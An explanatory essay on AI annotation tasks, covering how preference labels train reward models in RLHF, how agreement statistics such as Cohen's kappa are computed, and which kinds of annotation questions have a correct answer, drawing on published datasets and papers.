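# Which AI annotation tasks have a correct answer

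## What annotators are asked, and what their answers are used for

An annotation task is a question a developer asks a person about an AI system's output, together with the answers the person may give. For example, the developer may ask whether a reply is true, whether a program runs, whether advice could hurt somebody, or which of two replies is better. The people who answer are called annotators (some papers call them labelers or crowdworkers), and they are often contractors hired through an agency or an online marketplace. Developers use the answers, or labels, to train new systems and to measure finished ones.

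These questions look alike on a screen, but they differ in what could make an answer right. The right answer may depend on a fact, a rule the developer wrote, or what a group of people thinks. For a few questions, annotators have only their own taste to go on. Developers tend to process the answers the same way for every kind of question.

### From one choice to a trained system

MultiPref is a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs of AI replies. In one pair, both replies answer a user's question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces parts of both. One reply is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors, starting with style. The main point of the other, which is 53 words long, is that the choice depends on personal preference. Four annotators judge each pair, and according to *ResponseRank*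 (2025) two of the four hold a graduate degree in the relevant field. Each annotator picks the better reply or declares a tie, and marks the preference as slight or significant.

Suppose that three of the four annotators pick the short reply and one picks the long one. A majority vote turns the four answers into a single label, "short reply preferred", and discards the dissenting answer. Zhang and colleagues describe this vote as standard practice in training on data with several annotators per item. Other projects collect only one answer per item. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a system that offered two replies at every turn. The crowdworker's pick was used as the label.

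The developer then trains a reward model on the labels. This is a second AI model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the score r. A widely used formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of two replies into a prediction about annotators:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a probability of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices annotators made.

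If the developer trains on all four answers about the necklace, the best fit for that pair is a probability of 75%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1, but if the developer trains on the majority label alone, a wider gap always fits better. In practice, keeping every answer helps less than this suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways, and with either method the score gaps were about as wide for pairs that had divided the annotators as for pairs that had not.

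In the last step, the system that will serve the public writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Annotators ranked outputs for about 33,000 training prompts, and the final step used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Through the scores, a preference for short answers about necklaces can therefore affect replies that no annotator saw.

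Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, still call RLHF the dominant paradigm for aligning language models with human values. The preference labels don't have to come from people, though. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists an AI judge as the cheaper alternative to three human annotators per pair.

### Helpful, honest, harmless

The usual criteria for annotators who have to pick the better reply are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). A helpful system makes a clear attempt at the task, does it concisely, and asks for missing details. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right degree of confidence, so that claims made with 80% confidence turn out true 80% of the time. A harmless one avoids offensive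 or discriminatory language and politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. Askell and colleagues thought honesty more objective than the other two, but wrote that all three are "at least somewhat subjective" and that what people consider harmful varies between cultures.

Developers differ in how much of this they pass on. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. They also measured truthfulness instead of honesty. Honesty depends on what a model believes, which nobody can inspect, but anyone can in principle check its statements against the facts.

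The criteria can conflict, for instance when a user asks for something dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when they were collecting training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two outputs in opposite orders.

The questions also take different forms. In a comparison, the annotator picks the better or the worse of two outputs. Bai and colleagues, for example, had crowdworkers try to provoke bad behaviour and choose the more harmful reply. In a rating, the annotator places one output on a scale. A flag is a yes/no question about one output, such as whether it contains sexual content. Ouyang and colleagues combined all three forms in one interface. Their annotators first rated each output from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered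 a list of flags, then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. Ranking collects many comparisons at once, since four outputs form 6 pairs and nine form 36.

Each form leaves something out. A reply can win a comparison and still be false or useless, because the annotator only had to find it better than the other reply. Ratings avoid that problem, but annotators use the scale differently, so two people with the same opinion of a reply may give it a 5 and a 6. Flags cover only specific problems, so a reply can pass all of them and still be poor.

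The format of a question doesn't determine whether it has a correct answer. "Which reply contains more false statements?" is a comparison with a factual answer. "Is this output inappropriate for a customer assistant?", one of the flags that Ouyang and colleagues used, allows only a yes or a no, but two sensible employers might answer it differently.

### What a vote can mean

If four annotators check whether a reply gives the right melting point for silver, and three find no error but one does, somebody has made a mistake. When each annotator is right more often than not, and they don't tend to make the same mistakes, the majority's answer is better evidence than any one annotator's. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem makes this precise.

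The vote on the necklace was also three to one, with three annotators preferring the short reply and one preferring the long one. If the question was simply which reply they liked, the vote records only their preferences and is not evidence of a correct answer, so the annotator who was outvoted did not make a mistake.

The two results look identical on file, but they differ in what a developer can reasonably do next. If dissent is error, it makes sense to outvote it, discard items that attract a lot of it, and drop annotators who produce it too often. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated AI replies, collected up to five annotations per sample, kept the three that agreed most, and removed the annotations of people who consistently disagreed with others. This would probably clean the data for a question about melting points, but for a question of taste it removes the people with unusual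 tastes, so the remaining agreement is partly a product of the removal.

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, one unstated assumption of RLHF is that when annotators disagree, aggregation "recovers the true signal". They consider this a fair approximation when annotators understand the question in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers, as may well be the case when one reply is clearly better than the other. They also raise the possibility that an annotator has no opinion but still has to choose an answer, in which case the label is evidence of neither a correct answer nor a preference.

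Mixing up these cases is a concern because, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), averaging "presents a value-laden judgment as if it were a fact". The paper offers this as a hypothesis about AI training in general. Its evidence comes from a single dataset of hateful and offensive posts, with three annotators per post. A two-to-one split there could also mean that one annotator misread the post.

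OpenAI wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its announcement of InstructGPT, that aligning a system to the average annotator's preference may often be undesirable. It proposed giving more weight to a minority group's preferences when a text disproportionately affects that group. This is sensible if annotators' answers express what they want. For a factual question, such as the melting point of silver, one might give extra weight to metallurgists, but there is little reason to give it to the people the answer affects.

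### Measuring agreement

When several annotators answer the same question, researchers usually report how well the annotators agree. The common measures of agreement all compare annotators with one another, and none uses the correct answer, if there is one.

The simplest measure of agreement is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Suppose two annotators check ten replies for false statements. Both answer yes on four replies and no on another four. They disagree on the remaining two, with each annotator answering yes on one of them. Their agreement rate is 80%.

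Some of that agreement would have come about by luck. Each annotator answered yes half the time, and two people tossing coins would also match on about half the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. To find the chance agreement, one takes each possible answer, multiplies the shares of items to which the two annotators gave it, and adds up the products.

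Ouyang and colleagues report that their training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. When annotators choose between two options and pick each equally often, chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.726 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.45, which means that agreement was slightly less than halfway from chance to perfect. This conversion is rough because the annotators could also declare ties, which would change the chance level.

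A measure of agreement on ratings needs to account for the size of each disagreement, because a 6 against a 7 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7. Zhang and colleagues and the HelpSteer2 team both use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights a disagreement by the square of the difference between the two ratings, so the smaller one counts as 1 and the larger one as 36. Weighted kappa values are not directly comparable with unweighted ones.

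Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, allows for items that some of them skipped, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Suppose three annotators each answer a yes/no question about four replies. They all answer yes for one reply and no for another, and they split two to one on the remaining two, in opposite directions. In each split, two of the three pairs of annotators disagree, so the average share of disagreeing pairs over the four replies is (0 + 0 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.33. Six of the twelve labels are yes and six are no, so two labels drawn from them at random would differ with a probability of 72/132, or 0.55. Alpha is 1 − 0.33/0.55, about 0.39.

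Chance correction can also produce results that look absurd. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants can tell when to use a user's remembered preference in an answer and when to set it aside. Two annotators independently checked a sample of 400 situations, judging, among other things, whether the user's request was natural and answerable. On that question, one annotator rejected three situations and the other rejected six different ones, so they disagreed on 9 of the 400 and agreed on 97.75%.

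Two people who accept nearly everything will nearly always agree, whatever they are judging. Chance agreement here is 0.9925 × 0.985 + 0.0075 × 0.015, or 97.77%, slightly more than the annotators' actual agreement of 97.75%. Kappa is (0.97750 − 0.97773) / (1 − 0.97773), or −0.010, and alpha, from the same counts, is also about −0.010.

The same two people answered other questions about the same 400 situations:

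| Question | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Should the preference guide the answer here? | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 100% | undefined |

The agreement rates in the top two rows are 1.5 points apart, but the kappas are at opposite ends of the usual range. Lu and colleagues built the situations in pairs, one where the preference should apply and one where it should not, so both answers came up often and chance agreement was only about 50%. When asked whether the preference was valid, both annotators answered yes all 400 times. Chance agreement was therefore 100%, which makes kappa undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

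The sample contained at most nine exceptions to the dominant category, and the two annotators did not agree on any of them. As Lu and colleagues point out, agreement on the dominant category does not establish agreement on the exceptions. The −0.010 does not show that the annotators were careless, or that nobody can tell whether a request is answerable.

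## What it means for a label to be correct

To call a label correct, one has to compare it with something other than other annotators' answers, and that something varies by question. A standard is whatever makes one answer to an annotation task right and another wrong, if anything does. The ground truth is the answer that the standard makes right. It can differ from the label on file, as when a reply is labeled error-free but contains an error. It can also differ from a gold label, which is an answer that the project's owners treat as correct and use to check annotators.

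### Four kinds of standard

Silver melts at about 962 °C. Suppose a reply gives the figure as 1,064 °C, which is the melting point of gold, and all four annotators mark it as correct. All four labels are wrong, because the standard here is an independent fact, one that holds whatever annotators, developers or the public believe.

Other questions are about a set rule, a standard that someone with authority has set. A bank might forbid its chatbot to recommend particular shares and ask annotators whether a reply breaks the policy. Every annotator could get this wrong, for instance by overlooking a clause. The person who wrote the policy can also misread a reply or forget her own wording, but she can't be mistaken when she decides what the policy forbids, because her decision sets the standard. She may write a bad policy that annoys customers or lets bad advice through, but that doesn't change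 which replies break it.

The third possible standard is a fact about people, either what a population thinks or what a particular user wants. Suppose the question is "Would most adults in Texas find this joke offensive?" If four annotators in another country all said no, a survey in Texas could prove them wrong, and it could prove the developer wrong too. The Texan adults can't be wrong as long as each reports only their own reaction, because the question is about those reactions. They could still be wrong about each other, if each is untroubled by the joke but assumes the neighbours would mind. Questions of this kind need to name a population because the same lyric may offend people in one country and not in another. Until the population is named, the label "offensive" is neither right nor wrong.

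The last case is personal taste, where two annotators can differ without either being mistaken, as when they say which of the two necklace replies they like better. An annotator might click the wrong button and so misreport her taste, but nobody else's answer could show that. Philosophers dispute whether disagreement without error is really possible, but the ordinary idea of it is enough to start sorting annotation tasks.

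Four questions separate these cases:

| Standard | Could every annotator be wrong? | Could the rule's author be wrong? | Could the whole population be wrong? | Must one of two disagreeing annotators have erred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set rule | Yes | No, not about where the line runs | Yes | Yes |
| Fact about people | Yes | Yes | No, not about its own views | Yes |
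| Personal taste | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" in the first column means only that a label can be wrong. The next two columns show whose answer, if anyone's, would settle which label is correct. All the tests are about what is possible in principle, not what is likely. They apply when annotators are answering the same question about the same population, because two people with different populations in mind can give different answers and both be right.

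Moral questions are harder to classify. Whether it is wrong for an AI system to help a student cheat might be an independent fact or might depend on what people think, and philosophers disagree about which.

### Whether an answer exists and whether anyone can find it

None of the four tests covers whether annotators can know the answer. The number of birds that flew over Paris on 1 May 1900 was either above a million or not, and nobody will ever find out which. More practically, if a reply recommends a dose of a medicine, the dose is right or wrong, but annotators without medical training may have to guess which. Their guesses may agree or disagree, but that doesn't change the correct dose.

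Annotators can also agree when a question has no correct answer. If asked whether they prefer a polite greeting or an insult from a chatbot, nearly all would choose the polite greeting. Even if all of them did, their labels would only show their preferences, because someone who preferred the insult would not be mistaken.

A question can have a correct answer even if many people get it wrong. In the Wason selection task, a well-known puzzle, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"? The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people pick the 4, but the rule doesn't require even numbers to have vowels behind them, so nothing behind the 4 could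 break it.

Only about 10% to 20% of people solve this puzzle when working alone, so a developer who took a majority vote of separate annotators would very probably record the wrong answer. Yet there is no doubt about the right answer, and small groups that discuss the puzzle do far better than individuals.

### Tasks with a demonstrable answer

The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis gave an account of why discussion helps with some tasks and not others in a 1986 paper on group problem solving. They called a task intellective if it has an answer that can be shown to be correct within a shared system of words or mathematics. Judgmental tasks, by contrast, call for evaluative, behavioural or aesthetic judgements with no demonstrably correct answer. Laughlin and Ellis treated the two types as the ends of a scale, and proposed four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

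1. The members of the group agree on the conceptual system, such as arithmetic.
2. They have enough information to solve the problem within it.
3. The members who don't have the right answer know enough to recognize it when someone proposes it.
4. The member who does have the right answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to the others.

When all four hold, one correct member can be enough to persuade the whole group. Psychologists call this "truth wins". *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* notes that this may give discussion an advantage over majority rule, since one person can correct a mistaken majority. According to the studies it reviews, the strength of the argument persuades the majority, and neither the speaker's confidence nor stating the right answer without an argument has the same effect.

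Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, gives the investigation of the Space Shuttle Challenger disaster as an example. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the 14-person team looking for the cause, compressed a sample of the material from the rocket's O-ring seals and put it in ice water. The material stayed compressed for a while, so everybody in the room could see that it would not seal properly in the cold. Niccum also describes how a team of management researchers tried to measure demonstrability. They wrote 42 statements such as "My group had a shared understanding of what we were trying to do", had about 200 people rate how well each fitted the four conditions, and kept the best 12 as a questionnaire for working groups.

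Annotators usually have no such discussion. They answer separately and the developer counts their votes, so the fourth condition fails even when the question is easy to settle by argument. This can make a correct label much less likely. Suppose each annotator independently has a 15% chance of solving a problem like the card puzzle. With three annotators, at least two must solve it for the majority vote to be right, which happens about 6% of the time. With five annotators, the majority is right under 3% of the time. If the annotators could talk, and one correct member always persuaded the rest, the group would be right whenever at least one of them solved the problem. The probability of that is 39% with three annotators and 56% with five.

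Adding annotators therefore makes the vote less likely to be right and the discussion more likely to be. The vote gets worse because each annotator here is wrong more often than not, the reverse of the usual case in Condorcet's theorem. *The more the merrier?*, a study of groups whose members work separately, likewise warns that enlarging such a group may harm its decisions. It adds that when a solution is hard to demonstrate, members who failed to find it may not recognize it when someone else proposes it, so the majority may never settle on the right answer.

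However, the 39% and 56% assume ideal discussions. Laughlin (2011), in *Basic Concepts in Group Problem Solving*, writes that experiments have established that cooperative groups outperform individuals on a wide range of problems. But Friedkin and Bullo, in *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences*, describe the classic findings on when truth wins as mixed, and argue that the results depend partly on how group members influence one another's opinions.

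Demonstrability is also a narrower idea than having a correct answer. A pharmacist can demonstrate the right dose to other pharmacists, but perhaps not to four annotators who have never studied pharmacology, because they fail the third condition. The right dose is still a matter of fact. People can also demonstrate answers that aren't independent facts. If a policy is clearly written, one annotator can point to the clause that the others missed. A good survey can settle what most adults in Texas think of a joke.

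### What annotators do for the developer

Knowing the standard doesn't explain why a developer should defer to annotators at all. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles they might play. Suppose the annotators call a reply offensive, but the system's designer, who has read the same reply, thinks it isn't.

If the annotators' role is extension, they apply the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. The designers can overrule them, because an annotator who departs from the designers' view has failed at the job. If their role is evidence, they give the designers a reason to believe something, and rational designers have to take their answers into account. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or what a community thinks. If their role is authority, they give the designers a reason to act whether or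 not the designers are persuaded. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a "mini-legislature". A lone contractor doesn't have this authority, but Coyne suggests that annotators can acquire it if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their answers.

How a developer should hire annotators and handle their answers depends on the role. For extension, it makes sense to test applicants against the designers' gold labels and keep the ones who match. Coyne classes the InstructGPT project as extension, since Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. For evidence about facts, a developer wants people who know the subject, and a single yes/no label may be enough. For evidence about a community,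 the annotators should resemble the community, and the developer should record the percentage who say yes. For authority, the annotators should also be representative, and Coyne thinks neither gold labels nor agreement rates are a suitable check on them.

Mixing these causes problems. If a team wants to learn what the public finds offensive but drops annotators who disagree with the designers, it defeats its own purpose. Coyne also sees a risk to accountability, because a company could claim that it deferred to experts or the public when it had selected and corrected its annotators until they agreed with it. The company would then appear less responsible for harmful outputs than it is.

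Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each question, and says that the choice depends mainly on the standard underneath it. He gives four examples:

| Subject | Question | Recommended role | Coyne's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Should the system sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps mixed with evidence | There is no objective answer, and the designers have property rights in the system |
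| Political controversy | Should the system take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | There is a fact about who won, but refusing to say raises questions of democratic legitimacy |
| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about people's views | There is no objective answer, so the developer has to consult community standards |
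| Factual accuracy | Is the system's judgement about a medication dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | There is a clear objective answer, and the designers know no more than the annotators |

The roles don't correspond one to one with the four kinds of standard. In the extension role, the standard is either a set rule or the designers' unwritten preferences, which annotators have to guess. In the evidence role, the standard must exist before anyone votes, whether it is an independent fact or a fact about people. In the authority role, there may be no correct answer until annotators vote, and the vote then works like writing a set rule. The style row allows a mixture because annotators may know better than the designers what customers like. If they do, their answers are evidence of a fact about people, although the designers can still choose a tone that customers dislike.

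The reason given for the dosage is incomplete. If the designers know no more than the annotators, they have a reason not to overrule the annotators, but not a reason to trust them. The answers of four people who don't know the dose are poor evidence of it, even if they answer independently. Coyne allows for this elsewhere in the paper, saying that annotators with the relevant expertise should take priority and that a developer may even exclude the others.

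### Who won the election, and whether a chatbot should say so

The row on political controversy is the most useful test of the scheme. Joe Biden's win in the 2020 US presidential election is an independent fact, so a reply that names somebody else as the winner is false even if every annotator and most of the public believe it. Yet for this row Coyne recommends authority, the role with the least connection to facts.

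The reason is that the question in his table is whether the system should take a stance or refuse to answer, and the election result doesn't settle that. Someone could accept that Biden won and still think a company's chatbot should stay out of politics, or could think that refusing to state a plain fact is itself a political act. Coyne blurs the two questions a little. In the table he grants that there is an objective fact, which fits the election result. In his discussion he says that there seems to be none, or that people reasonably disagree about it, which fits the decision whether to answer.

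This distinction also limits what the mini-legislature can do. If a representative panel decided that the chatbot must decline questions about elections, the developer would, on Coyne's view, have a reason to comply, but the panel could not change the fact of who won an election.

The subject can stay the same while the standard changes with each rewording:

- "Does this reply name the right winner?" asks about an independent fact.
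- "Does this reply follow the company's policy on elections?" asks about a set rule.
- "Would most American adults want the chatbot to answer this question?" asks about a fact about people.
- "Do you prefer the reply that answers or the one that declines?" asks for personal taste.

The standard therefore depends on the wording of the question, including any instructions that come with it, and not on its topic. Some questions about politics have factual answers, and some questions about chemistry are matters of taste, such as which of two correct explanations of melting is more pleasant to read. Rewording a question can give it a correct answer when it had none before. Two annotators can disagree about which of two jokes is funnier without either being wrong, but if they disagree about which joke most readers would find funnier, at least one of them is wrong. The reworded question is a different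 one, however, and may not be the one the project needs answered.

A question's wording can set the standard for a correct label only if it is specific enough. Coyne gives the example "Evaluate whether this output is offensive", which is compatible with all three of his roles. He suggests wordings that lean toward one role. "Which best fits company policy?" points to the designers' view, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for evidence about others, and "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" invites the annotator to decide. Developers who want labels for harmful content must also choose between asking annotators to apply a rule and asking for their opinion.

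When a question doesn't specify a standard, each annotator has to choose one. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne objects that an annotator couldn't tell from this whether to follow company policy, community standards or her own understanding of the words. One annotator may try to guess the company's view while another gives her own, and the dataset then treats their answers to different questions as answers to the same one. Coyne thinks this may partly explain why agreement between annotators is often low. His explanation is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much of the disagreement it accounts for.

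### Sorting the questions is itself a judgement

Someone has to decide which kind of standard a question has, and people may disagree about that too. If they do, the difficulty of saying whether a label is correct becomes the difficulty of saying whether that decision is correct.

An experiment in sorting questions gives some idea of how much people disagree. *CRESOWLVE* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on puzzles from the Russian quiz game "What? Where? When?". In one, French craftsmen give Thomas Jefferson a present made from African materials. Two parts of it are now missing, perhaps because someone removed them to spare the representative of a young republic embarrassment. The present is a chess set, and the missing parts are the two kings. The language model GPT-4o sorted 2,413 such puzzles into 352 "factual" ones, which need little beyond retrieving and reasoning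 about facts, and 2,061 "creative" ones, which need a leap like the one from a republic to missing kings.

To check the sorting, two of the researchers independently relabelled 50 puzzles, then calculated the agreement among their labels and the model's. The raw agreement was 0.77, and Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.55. If the 0.77 is the average over the three pairs of raters, then all three chose the same label for about 33 puzzles and split two to one on the other 17. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so lopsided labels don't explain the modest kappa. The disagreements were concentrated on borderline puzzles.

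This is only indirect evidence about sorting questions by their standards. One of the three raters was a language model, so the 0.55 doesn't measure how well two people agree. More importantly, every puzzle had a set answer, and the raters were judging what kind of thinking it requires, not whether it has a correct answer. Still, they disagreed on about a third of a small sample, using two categories that the researchers had defined themselves.

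In the same check, the raters also tagged each puzzle with the fields of knowledge it draws on. Ismayilzada and colleagues measured agreement on these tags with Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected statistic that copes better with lopsided labels, and obtained 0.85 overall but only 0.53 for history. The raters differed over whether the history tag covered historical figures or only historical events. A one-line rule would have settled this, as it would many questions about AI outputs. A developer who can't decide whether "offensive" refers to a policy or to public opinion can choose either meaning and rewrite the question to specify it.

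More direct evidence comes from *Does Anyone Know the Answer to that Question?* (Karlsson, Allwood and Buratti, 2016), a study in which 476 people judged 22 questions. About half the participants judged whether each question could be answered today, and the rest judged when, if ever, it could be. The researchers expected people to agree about whether some of the questions were answerable, and to agree less about others. A few were "illusion" questions from geometry and physics, which looked like school exercises but lacked information needed to solve them. Participants rated these as less answerable than the questions with high expected agreement, but more answerable than those with lower expected agreement. People who believed more strongly that knowledge is certain tended to rate the questions with lower expected agreement as more answerable.

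So a person's general outlook can affect whether a question seems to have an answer. But the illusion questions also show that this judgement can be mistaken. Suppose a problem gives two sides of a triangle as 3 cm and 4 cm and asks for the third, without giving any angle. The third side could be any length between 1 cm and 7 cm. Anyone who thinks the problem has a single solution is wrong, even if everybody agrees with them, because in this case whether there is a correct answer doesn't depend on opinion. There is no similar proof of whether "Is this reply harmful?" has a correct answer, and two careful people could apply the four tests to it and get different results.

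## What the published agreement rates show

Two careful people may disagree about whether a question has a correct answer. We could use agreement rates to decide if questions with a correct answer had high rates and questions of taste had low ones. The best-known rates come from three projects. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement among the annotators who ranked outputs for InstructGPT, and Bai and colleagues compared their crowdworkers' choices with those of researchers at Anthropic. Earlier, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had annotators and researchers choose the better of two summaries, mostly of Reddit posts.

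| Project | Who was compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Two training annotators | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| InstructGPT | Two held-out annotators | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Anthropic's chat data | A researcher and a crowdworker | about 63% |
| Summaries | Two researchers | 73% ± 4 |
| Summaries | A researcher and an annotator | 77% ± 2 |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose the annotators who produced training labels for InstructGPT. They selected people who flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs much as the researchers did, wrote good replies to sensitive prompts, and together felt able to recognize sensitive speech about many groups. The held-out annotators came from the same vendors but took no test and produced no training labels. They agreed with each other almost five percentage points more often than the screened annotators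 did. If the test had selected people who were better at finding correct answers, one would expect the reverse. However, the two groups may have judged different outputs, and any annotators agree more often when one output is plainly better.

In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, agreement on the question "Which summary is better?" ranged from about 65% to about 95%. Annotators agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time when the least proficient annotators judged the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries by the same model. The rate was about 85% when the most proficient annotators judged the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and one written by a person. The researchers agreed with each other 65% to 80% of the time over a similar range, and about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. Perhaps one researcher pointed out what the other had missed,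 as happens in Laughlin and Ellis's demonstrable tasks, or perhaps they settled on a common rule.

The table's two rates for summaries both come from comparisons between outputs of one model, so it is fairer to compare them with each other than with the other rows. On these comparisons, the annotators agreed with the researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed among themselves. The annotators' training may explain this. On some practice comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and Stiennon and colleagues kept only those who reached a minimum level of agreement with the researchers. The team also left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, which removes some close calls.

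Bai and colleagues instead picked crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and measured agreement only afterwards, on about 320 examples. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about five points either way. They also suspected the sample was poor, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. But they had kept a comparison in the dataset only if the crowdworker's preference was stronger than the weakest the interface allowed. That should have raised the agreement rate, yet 63% is the lowest in the table.

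The crowdworkers also knew what they wanted from the chat, such as what kind of letter they needed help with, while researchers who read the chat later had to guess. If "more helpful" means more helpful to the person who asked, some of the disagreement may come from researchers guessing wrong.

These rates alone can't show which annotation tasks have a correct answer, because none of them separates one kind of question from another. Ouyang and colleagues sorted their prompts into ten uses, including brainstorming, summarization and answering questions from a given text, but their two rates combine all ten. The 63% comes from a dataset that mixes choices of the more helpful reply with choices of the more harmful one. Stiennon and colleagues studied only summaries.

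### Rates by task

A few other projects do report separate rates. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), annotators chose the best of four outputs, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. In one task they chose the most positive and happy continuation of a passage of fiction, and in another the best summary of a Reddit post. Two of the researchers later answered 100 of the questions themselves.

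| Who was compared | Happiest continuation | Best summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and an annotator | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

The top row suggests that summaries are more objective. The middle row suggests the opposite, though its margins overlap, and the bottom row shows almost no difference. The questions were the same in every row, but their ordering changed with who answered them, so the ordering can't reflect whether the questions have correct answers.

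Agreement can also vary with the topic. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, which of two long AI-written reports they preferred. Three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If the two answers were about equally common, these values correspond to agreement of about 75% for law and 67% for the arts.

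Lv and colleagues call law and science more verifiable, and the arts and daily life inherently subjective. The explanation is plausible, but in every field the experts were choosing between two good reports, which is not a factual question. Before the experts saw the reports, the team had removed those with evident factual errors or muddled citations and kept the two best for each query. An expert who preferred one report on tenancy law to another was therefore not deciding a point of law.

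Another recent dataset shows almost no difference in agreement by topic. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared pairs of replies on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Weighted kappa was 0.896 for general requests, 0.894 for science and mathematics, and 0.897 for code. But these figures may hide a difference in objectivity between code and everyday chat, because the team filtered out disagreement. As with HelpSteer2, they kept only the three labels that agreed most, out of up to five per pair, and discarded the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. If five people chose at random between two answers, at least three would always match, so this procedure would find perfect agreement. With six steps, it still raises agreement, but by less. Wang and colleagues explain that a large disagreement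 suggests either that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important, and they removed both kinds of pair.

The wording of a question can affect agreement more than its subject does. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had more than 70 crowdworkers judge answers to provocative prompts in two stages. First, the crowdworkers flagged an answer as unsafe if, taken together with its prompt, it fell under any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or animal abuse. Then they ranked several answers to the same prompt, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. They agreed on 81.68% of the safety flags, 62.39% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons.

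So questions about harm had both the highest and the lowest rates. Lopsided labels don't explain the difference, since 55% of the flags were "unsafe" and 45% "safe", which puts chance agreement at about 51%. The list of categories may have helped by giving annotators a set rule to apply. The flag may also have been the easier task. Instructions for making a bomb are plainly unsafe, but it is hard to say which of two sets of such instructions is less harmful. The harmlessness comparisons had the lowest agreement even though Ji and colleagues required every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one, which decided part of the ranking in advance.

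In *Safe RLHF*, a sibling project, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of covering helpfulness and safety in a single question. Crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately, but only 61.65% when asked for one overall preference. When a reply is more helpful but less safe than its rival, the overall preference depends on how the annotator weighs the two, and the instructions may leave that to her. Coyne suggested that annotators disagree partly because they answer different questions. The five-to-seven-point gap is a rough estimate of how much disagreement this can explain in one project.

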